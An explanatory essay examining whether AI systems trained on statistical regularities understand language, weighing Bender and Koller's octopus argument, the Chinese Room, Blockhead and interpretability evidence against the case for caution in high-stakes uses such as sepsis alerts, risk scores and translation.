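# AI pattern-matching, understanding and the case for caution in high-stakes prediction

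## The argument for caution and the systems it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today get most of their abilities from data. To build a program that spots infections in hospital records or translates Portuguese into English, developers collect many examples and adjust the program until its outputs match them, rather than writing out the rules. A common objection is that programs built this way only find correlations and do not understand what they process, so people should not depend on them where mistakes could do serious harm. This concerns predictions, classifications and translations on which someone's health, liberty, safety or livelihood depends. Examples include an alert that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the English version of an asylum seeker's testimony.

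Critics often call what these systems do "pattern-matching", which means producing an output from regularities found in data. These regularities can be as shallow as two words tending to occur together or as abstract as a rule of grammar, and much of the dispute is about which kind the systems learn.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the 2021 paper that named language models "stochastic parrots". In a March 2025 debate, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that language models train only on the form of words, not on how people use them in context, and that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its human reader makes sense of it. She urged people to refuse such systems in education, healthcare and the law. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, argued that understanding is a continuum and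 that people should try the tools and judge for themselves.

A separate complaint concerns the scoring tools that employers, lenders and courts use. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that some of these tools do not work and that others work as claimed but serve the wrong ends.

### The five steps

Several distinct claims lie between "it only matches patterns" and "do not rely on it":

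1. Developers train AI systems to fit statistical regularities.
2. Fitting regularities is not understanding.
3. A system without understanding fails when context matters or conditions change.
4. Such failures are hard to foresee and to notice.
5. Where errors are costly, people should therefore restrict their reliance on these systems.

These claims are of different kinds. How developers train a system is an engineering fact that anyone can look up. Whether fitting regularities can amount to understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means. It may mean linking language to things outside language, or representing a subject's structure well enough to handle new cases. Neither implies consciousness. How often systems fail, and how often anyone notices, have to be measured. The conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what.

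### Training a predictive model

A predictive model takes the facts of a new case and outputs a score or a class. *Generative AI vs. Predictive AI* (Rose, 2025) describes such models as learning from historical, labelled data. For a sepsis model, the historical data might be the age, temperature, heart rate and blood results of 100,000 past patients, each labelled 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not.

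Training then needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called a loss. A common choice for a yes-or-no outcome is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model gives for sepsis and y is the label. Suppose a patient did develop sepsis and the model gave a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. Had the model given 0.7, the loss would have been about 0.36, and had it given 0.01, about 4.61, so confident mistakes cost the most. An algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that set how much each input counts) a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all the patients. When the loss stops falling on records held back from training, the developers stop. Someone then chooses a threshold, say 0.6, above which the score sets off an alert.

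Nothing in that formula refers to why a patient fell ill. If doctors tend to order a certain blood test when they already suspect sepsis, the order itself predicts sepsis, and using it lowers the model's loss. The label is also only what somebody recorded. For example, courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records developers train on mostly show who was arrested again.

### Training a language model

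A language model starts from a similar procedure with a different label: the next piece of text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard account. The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each position in a text it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

that is, the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be".

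Given the text "The best pet is a", a model might give "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and everything else 0.2. If the next word in the training data is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.2, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to give "cat" a slightly higher probability next time. Developers repeat this over trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

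*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the same pet sentence to explain a view it goes on to dispute, that a language model is a giant tally of how often "dog" follows those words and how often "cat" does. Some programs did work by such tallies, but most long strings of words occur only once, so their tables had no entry for a new sentence. A modern language model instead turns each token into a list of numbers and revises those numbers through many layers, using the surrounding words, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to carry information about "class". Whether this amounts to more than an elaborate tally depends on the trained model and cannot be determined from the training objective alone.

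Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, describes the further training that turns a base model into a usable product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards the kinds of outputs people prefer. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code, and strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and training rewards the steps that lead to good answers.

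This last method fits poorly with the view that a model imitates the text it was trained on. The model is rewarded when its proof is correct, whether or not the proof resembles anything a person has written. It is fair to reply that the model is still picking up regularities, now in what succeeds, but this broadens "fitting statistical regularities" so much that almost any learning from experience would qualify, including a human apprentice's.

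### Interpolation and extrapolation

Sceptics who know all this often make a more careful claim, that trained models interpolate well and extrapolate badly. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction for inputs in regions well supported by the training data, where inputs are close enough to the training examples under some suitable notion of similarity. Extrapolation is prediction where the training data offer little or no support. A sepsis model trained on adults interpolates when it scores a 60-year-old in the hospital that supplied its data, and extrapolates when it scores a newborn.

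The line between interpolation and extrapolation is easy to draw for ages, but for language it depends almost entirely on what counts as similar. Most long sentences are new, so if similarity means the same words in the same order, a language model extrapolates nearly always and does it well. If similarity means a familiar topic in familiar grammar, the same model hardly ever extrapolates. Anyone who claims that language models "only interpolate" should therefore state how they measure similarity, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

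In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, who said that the proof uses many things that people "had toyed with" but had never put together. One could call that interpolation among known techniques, but the word would then cover the proof of a theorem that Keating had not expected to see proved in his lifetime.

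Some evidence supports the sceptics. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to how a task is phrased or structured can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that some successes depended on the task being familiar.

### Two kinds of system, two bodies of evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, imagine a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. The word "AI" causes the same confusion in this debate. People cite the failure of a courtroom risk score as proof that chatbots cannot reason, and they cite a chatbot's exam results as a reason to trust a risk score.

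Neither inference is sound. A risk score comes from a narrow model with a fixed list of inputs, and it predicts something that has not happened yet. If the inputs do not contain the information that settles whether a person will reoffend, a more sophisticated model cannot extract it. In translation, by contrast, the whole source text is available, and a bilingual reader can compare the two versions the same day. The two technologies have also improved at different speeds. In Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted fast-improving tools that generate text and images with predictive tools that had not kept up with the claims made for them.

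The two overlap when someone asks a language model for a prediction, for instance by pasting in a patient's notes and requesting a probability of sepsis. The model draws on far more general knowledge than a narrow score does, but the outcome is still in the future and the notes may leave out important information.

### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can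 also finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its strongest generally available model, lists scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, but only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects.

The unevenness of AI performance matters as much for high-stakes use as its peaks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom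 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The working-week figure needs some care too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines its headline measure as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks are well specified, and a computer can score them. A hospital would want to know the length at which models succeed 99% of the time. METR does not publish that figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, though it expects the trend at that level to be similar.

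### Taking the steps one at a time

A reader can accept that developers train these systems to fit regularities and still deny that this rules out understanding. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that, because pretraining minimises error in predicting tokens, a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. This argument ignores the later training and confuses the pressure that shaped a system with what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever leaves more offspring, but it produced eyes that see. Rejecting the argument does not show that any model understands anything, which would take evidence about trained models.

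One can also deny that these systems understand without relying on the premise about statistics. Bender's case rests on text leaving out the speaker, the situation and how people use the words. That would count equally against a program whose rules a linguist had written entirely by hand.

Even if a system lacks understanding, it may still be reliable. A tide table for a harbour is fitted to past tides there, and sailors trust their boats to it. If engineers dredge the harbour, the table may go wrong, so the worry about changed conditions is real, but the harbourmaster knows about the dredging and can order a new table. People who understand their subject also fail when conditions change. The case for caution therefore depends on showing that pattern-matching systems fail more often, or worse, than the people they would replace.

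Frequent failures can still be easy to detect. People can trust the Riemann proof without settling whether Claude understands the zeta function, because the proof-checkers would have rejected a false step. By contrast, when a judge keeps a defendant in custody because of a high risk score, no one will ever learn whether that person would have reoffended, so the records will not show if the score was wrong.

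The case for caution can also be made without premises about understanding. Narayanan argues that hiring and sentencing tools predict badly or serve bad purposes, an objection that would hold even if the tools understood people perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues from failure rates, and its argument would hold even if language models were shown to be more than parrots. Using evidence from before December 2025, it found that developers could lower these rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

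The first four steps, even if all are granted, also do not determine how much restriction should follow. Bender said that synthetic text is worse than nothing in strained services such as healthcare and the courts. Whether that is true depends on what help is otherwise available as well as on the system itself. It may well be true in a courtroom with a qualified interpreter present, and false in a clinic at night where nobody on duty speaks the patient's language.

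## What it means to understand language

The most careful defence of the claim that fitting regularities is not understanding is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published in 2020, before Bender compared language models to parrots. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They had models such as GPT-2 in mind, which was tiny by present standards, but their argument covers any system trained only on form, so size alone does not exempt a later model.

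### The argument from form

Form, as they use the word, is anything about language that one can observe: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, that is, the things speakers want to get across or get done. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand is to get from e to i. "Open the window!" goes with a wish about a particular window, and a listener who never works out the wish has not understood the sentence in this sense.

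An expression (e) has a conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it. To get from e to the speaker's intent (i), the listener first recovers that meaning, then uses what they know about the speaker and the situation to work out the rest, which can be most of what the speaker means. Bender and Koller borrow the example of a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The photographer wants them to pose with a hand inside their coat, which they couldn't learn from a dictionary entry for "Napoleon".

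With these definitions the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. Understanding an expression requires a grasp of that relation.
3. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
4. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, and does not understand.

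Bender and Koller can define their terms as they like, and a pure language model does train only on text. But their claim that expressions alone do not carry enough information needs defending.

### The octopus

They defend it with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A types. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

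The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but he has noticed that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A. She has a few sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller typed the same plea into GPT-2, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

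The argument depends on A's satisfaction with the reply about the catapult as much as on the bear attack. A assumed that somebody meant something by the message, and she worked out what they meant. In the 2025 debate, Bender said that people do the same when they read chatbot output.

Bender and Koller's bear example is less convincing than it was. The octopus has read only the messages of two people, whereas a model trained on the web has been trained on a great deal of writing about bears by people who have met them. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. But this assumes that memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning. A pocket calculator correctly answers sums that nobody listed for it, and a system that generalises from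 finite text might similarly answer messages that nobody has sent before.

Bender and Koller make the point more cleanly with two further thought experiments. In one, developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run a program. In the other, they train it on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then ask how many dogs in a certain picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and unfair. The tests are unfair because the training data lack what the model is asked to produce, and Bender and Koller think the data used to train language models lack meaning in the same way.

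The Java case is harder for Bender and Koller than it looks. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the output a program should give. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise unit tests. That condition seems unnecessary. Suppose the training text contains a check that add(3, 4) equals 7. A model that has to predict the token after "equals" lowers its loss by working out the sum, even if it has not been equipped to recognise unit tests. For a programming language, then, ordinary text contains samples of the relation between form and meaning. A sceptic can answer that this works because Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as a pairing of inputs with outputs, and both can be written down, whereas words like "coconut" refer to physical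 objects that text cannot contain.

Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a recording, and toddlers learned a new word from someone who was paying attention to the same object as they were but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a quite different learner could extract from trillions of words, far more than any child hears.

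### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

Bender and Koller trace their line of argument back to John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was a philosopher at Berkeley, and his target was a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. Some people concluded that it understood the story.

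Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions about a story and the ones going out are answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running such rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either.

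The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

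That answer is less decisive than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* includes a response from the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block, who say that the result would be like two people in one head. If someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer that comes out is not Searle's and has nothing to do with his breakfast. His failure to understand the conversation is therefore poor evidence that nothing understands it. But the systems reply does not show that anything does. Searle complains that it simply insists the system must understand, which is a fair objection to the reply's positive claim. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) applies the systems reply to language models, where it likewise weakens the case against understanding without showing that the models understand.

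Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, and he holds that it would still understand nothing, just as an adding machine understands nothing. His argument therefore cannot help the case for caution by showing that systems without understanding make more mistakes, because the missing understanding changes none of the answers. The octopus example is different, because Bender and Koller expect the octopus to be found out.

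Their other predecessor is Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad, then a psychologist at Princeton, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains every word in more Chinese. The learner looks up a symbol, finds only other symbols, looks those up, and never learns what any of them means. This might just be possible for a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they can draw on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way.

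Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. A learner needs some elementary words, such as "horse", that it can apply by sight, using features that reliably distinguish horses from anything that might be confused with them. It can then connect other words to the world indirectly, through definitions made of words it already has. Harnad suggested neural networks as the natural mechanism for picking out the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he was criticizing only the symbol-and-rule programs of his day, while Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks as well. If Harnad is right, a system can talk about things it has never seen or touched, as long as it has connected enough words directly to the world to define the others.

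### What "stochastic parrot" asserts

A year after the octopus thought experiment, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as something that stitches word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. They also state that language models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form.

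In May 2026 Bender explained that the phrase is a description, not an argument or a testable hypothesis, although people have argued about it since it was coined as if the next model might refute it. She also allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in an "extremely thin way".

If the phrase "stochastic parrot" makes no testable claim, no exam result or mathematical proof can refute it, and people who offer one as a refutation have misread it. The phrase also cannot support a prediction about performance, because it fits every level of performance. Getting from "this system is a stochastic parrot" to "this system will mistranslate a patient's symptoms" requires evidence about mistranslation, and the phrase adds nothing to that evidence. It can still remind readers that fluent text leads them to imagine a speaker behind it, as A did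 with the octopus.

The remark about manipulating form looks more like a prediction, but it is one only if somebody can say in advance which tasks can be done that way. Writing a proof in Lean means manipulating form in the strictest sense, since a computer checks each step by its form, and language models now help mathematicians write such proofs. Few people in 2021 would have listed this among the tasks a "stochastic parrot" could do. If people add a task to the list whenever a model succeeds at it, the remark is true by definition.

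Bender's concession about images may matter more than her account of the phrase. The 2020 argument covers systems trained only to predict strings, and Bender and Koller said that it does not apply once the training data include something more, such as photographs, labels that state how two sentences are related, or a record of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers have trained many of the systems now proposed for hospitals on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on code that a computer ran. The premise that the training data contain only expressions is therefore false of these systems, and the remaining question is how much of the relation the extra training supplied.

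How much meaning a model can get from data beyond plain text probably varies with the subject. Running programs supplies the full meaning of Java as Bender and Koller define it. A captioned photograph of a coconut shows what it looks like but not how much it weighs or what a person on an island might want with it, so "thin" seems a fair word there. Human ratings of a model's answers fall somewhere in between. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, which next-token prediction does not obviously do. A sceptic would ask how often the raters checked the answers against the facts and how often they rewarded whatever sounded right.

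### Borrowed reference

Other critics think the octopus argument fails even for a model trained only on text. Suppose ants crawling across the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' pattern or Luke's text.

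The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Suppose that everything Luke knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence he read that morning. He has no true belief that would pick Peano out, and he could not tell him from Gödel. His text still says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, take this from the externalist theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, on which what a word refers to depends on its history. Luke got the word from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech, because "beech" refers to the trees botanists use it for.

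Putnam's Twin Earth example applies to the octopus. Twin Earth is exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people there write the same sentences about "water" as we do. The text therefore doesn't determine what the word refers to, as Bender and Koller say, but neither does anything in the speakers' heads. The word refers to whichever liquid was there when the speakers' community came to use it, and a model trained on our books inherits our word along with that history.

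Mandelkern and Linzen claim that a model's lack of contact with the world does not prevent its words from referring, and that the real question is whether the model belongs to a language community in the right way. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe two replies to this doubt. Koch argues that a system built to reproduce past usage preserves the link between a name and what it refers to without any intention. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough for people too, as when a small child repeats a name.

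A sceptic can grant nearly all of this. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask whether a model's words bear a relation to things, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn that relation. The octopus shows that the answers can differ. He got the word "coconut" from A and B, who got it from people who had handled coconuts, so on the externalist theory his word may well refer to coconuts, but he still could not find one on a table. Similarly, Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he believes about him is false. Externalism makes it hard to maintain that a model's sentences are meaningless in the way that marks left by ants are, but reference that requires so little knowledge is no reassurance to anyone who has to act on the sentence.

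### Meaning as a place in a web

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, challenge the definition of meaning instead. Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist at Berkeley and Felix Hill was a researcher at DeepMind. They point out that many terms, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have meaning without standing for any object. Even when a word names an ordinary object, its meaning seems to depend less on the object than one would expect. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or bigger than a house, and you would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly what you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered.

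On this view, known as conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word lies in its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. In physics, for example, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it could say very little about what any of them ultimately is. Text can teach such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

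They reply that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. People who did not know that water is H₂O also lacked some of the role of "water", and could not have identified it by its chemistry, but nobody concludes that the word meant nothing to them. On this view, having a concept is a matter of degree, and the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut.

Bender and Koller anticipated something like this. They say that relations among expressions are a kind of deep syntax, and that calling them meaning leaves out what people use language for. Millière and Buckner also list several difficulties within the theory. One is that if a concept's meaning is its place in the whole web, any change anywhere seems to alter every meaning at once. Block, who developed one version of the theory, required the web to run from sensory inputs to behaviour, and a text-only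 model has neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that theories which explain meaning by inference also need some contact with the world, since a speaker has to be able to do things like point at an animal and say "this is a cat".

These objections apply more to some words than to others. Nearly everything a competent speaker knows about "contract" or "prime number" can be put in writing, so Piantadosi and Hill seem to be right about those words. When a nurse calls a patient's skin "clammy", much of what matters is known by touch. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as one aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They also agree that models lack knowledge of the goals behind people's choice of words.

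Experiments on a model's internal representations are needed to tell whether it has acquired such roles or only something that resembles them on familiar questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, before most of those experiments existed, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded thought that training on text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language.

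### "It only predicts tokens"

The argument that a language model cannot understand language because it only predicts tokens does not rely on the octopus thought experiment or a theory of meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), which named the redescription fallacy, compares this argument to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing cells. These low-level descriptions are correct, but they don't settle what the parts can do when arranged properly. To be valid, the argument also needs a reason why nothing that fits the low-level description could have the ability in question.

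This answers the slogan but not Bender and Koller, who argue that the training data lacks the information a learner would need. Right or wrong, that is a claim about evidence, not just an unflattering description of the system. Millière and Buckner accept in their 2026 survey that training data and objectives can limit what a model learns. A sceptic might also say that the piano comparison is too favourable. Anyone can hear whether a piano produces harmony, so there is no need to debate its mechanism, but people disagree about what would show that a system understands language.

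### Blockhead

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the standard argument that answering every question as an intelligent person would is not enough to make a system intelligent. Block imagines a large team of clever people, with unlimited time and money, who write down a sensible reply to everything that anyone could say at every point in a conversation of limited length. They load the replies into a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as the people who wrote the table, but it only looks things up, and most philosophers agree that it is not intelligent. Block concluded that two systems can behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because of how they produce the behaviour.

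Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings.

No one could build Blockhead, because it would have to store too many exchanges. If only ten words made sense at each point in an exchange of 100 words, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges to store, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. They suggest treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, which evidence has to rule out before anyone credits a model with more than retrieving stored text.

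A complete Blockhead would be perfectly reliable in conversation, because its table contains a good reply to everything. A partial one is dangerous because it may fail on questions outside its table. Similarly, a model that saw the test questions during training can get a high score that is little evidence of how it will handle new cases. As long as the questions stay inside the table, nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether a system is a partial Blockhead or has worked the answers out. Good conversation therefore does not settle whether a system understands, and anyone who wants to rely on one has a practical reason to care how it gets its answers.

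### Which kinds of understanding affect reliability

Some of what people mean by "understanding" makes no difference to whether answers are right. Consciousness is the clearest case. Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this. The same entry retells a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Anyone who reads both languages can check the translation without settling whether the stadium understood Portuguese. Reference in the externalist sense is not much more useful as a guide to whether answers are right, since Luke's word refers successfully.

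Recovering a speaker's intent does affect reliability. When a patient tells a doctor "it's the same as last time", the right response depends on what happened last time, and a system that has only the sentence must ask or guess. A doctor new to the ward is in the same position until they read the patient's notes. In cases like this, the useful criticism of the system is that it lacked a specific fact about the situation and did not ask for it.

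A system needs to connect words with things to do jobs such as describing an X-ray or judging from a photograph whether a mole has changed. When both the input and the output are text, lacking that connection matters only to the extent that it stops the system from inferring something it needs. Bender and Koller come close to saying this. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate, unlinked collections of text in two languages. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. A hospital could therefore accept their whole argument and still not know whether to expect a bad translation.

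Understanding language, in the sense that bears most directly on reliability, means representing a subject's structure well enough to handle new cases. A program that flags patients at risk of seizures from their medical notes might learn that "no history of" reverses what comes after it, or it might learn only that the word "seizures" usually goes with a flag. The two versions would agree on most notes but differ on one that says "no history of seizures". Bender and Koller cite a real case of this kind from 2019, in which BERT, an early Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated one part of the original.

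## What models learn from patterns in data

A language model completing "The keys to the cabinet" can follow either of two patterns in its training data. "Cabinet is" occurs far more often than "cabinet are", which favours "is", but verbs agree with their subject, here "keys", which favours "are". Only the second pattern gives a grammatical sentence. Knowing that AI "only matches patterns" is therefore not enough to predict the model's next word, because that depends on which pattern it follows.

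### From memorised text to rules

In their 2025 survey, Beckmann and Queloz propose a hierarchy of the mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models. At the bottom, a model reproduces a passage it has memorised word for word. Slightly higher up, it uses statistics about short sequences of words, or rules of thumb based on shallow correlations.

Beckmann and Queloz count three kinds of internal organisation in a model as varieties of understanding, by which they mean registering how things are connected. A model can form a "feature", an internal representation that responds to the same thing under many descriptions. It can link features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It can also replace a store of separate facts with a compact mechanism that generates them all.

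Suppose a network is learning clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, from 100 of the 144 possible sums. A table of those 100 sums doesn't give the answers to the other 44, but a rule for adding hours does. Researchers have watched small networks move from a memorised table to a rule during training. A network memorises its examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly starts to do well on them, which researchers call "grokking". The network usually becomes simpler by standard measures as this happens, as one would expect if it were replacing a long table with a short rule.

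Beckmann and Queloz stress that the higher mechanisms do not replace the lower ones. A single language model can use a general rule for one task and a memorised phrase for another, so its place in the hierarchy depends on which mechanism handles a particular task.

### Decoding and intervention

The simplest way to find out whether a model has learned grammar is to test its behaviour. Researchers give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. They repeat the test with many sentences and grammatical constructions, and Millière and Buckner report that modern models' predictions follow abstract grammatical structure. This matters historically because the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that word statistics could not separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

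A model can choose the right verb for a shallow reason. In "The keys to the cabinet are", "keys" is both the subject and the first noun, so a model that always made verbs agree with the first noun would get this sentence right but fail on "Behind the doors the cabinet is". Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by controlling a model's training data. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences with the subject right next to the verb. These models still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

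Researchers can also study what happens inside a model. As the model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Millière and Buckner set two conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to count as representing something, such as whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural.

The information condition is that the activations carry the information. To test it, researchers train a second, much simpler model called a probe. If h is the list of activations, a typical probe calculates

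P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The researchers adjust w and b on sentences whose subjects they have already labelled, then try the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the information is there to be decoded.

Finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it. A patient's file contains a date of birth, from which anyone could work out a star sign, but doctors don't choose treatments by star sign. Probes can also detect the wrong thing. Millière and Buckner cite work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann on probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. These probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original set.

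The use condition is that the model relies on the information, and testing it means changing the activations. One simple method replaces h with

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

which removes the part of h that lies along the direction w. Since w·h′ = 0, the probe now gives the same answer for every sentence. The researchers then let the model carry on from h′. If it still writes "are" after "keys" and "is" after "key", it was getting the number from somewhere else. If its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was relying on what the researchers removed. Karim Lasri and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022 and found that erasing information about number did impair agreement.

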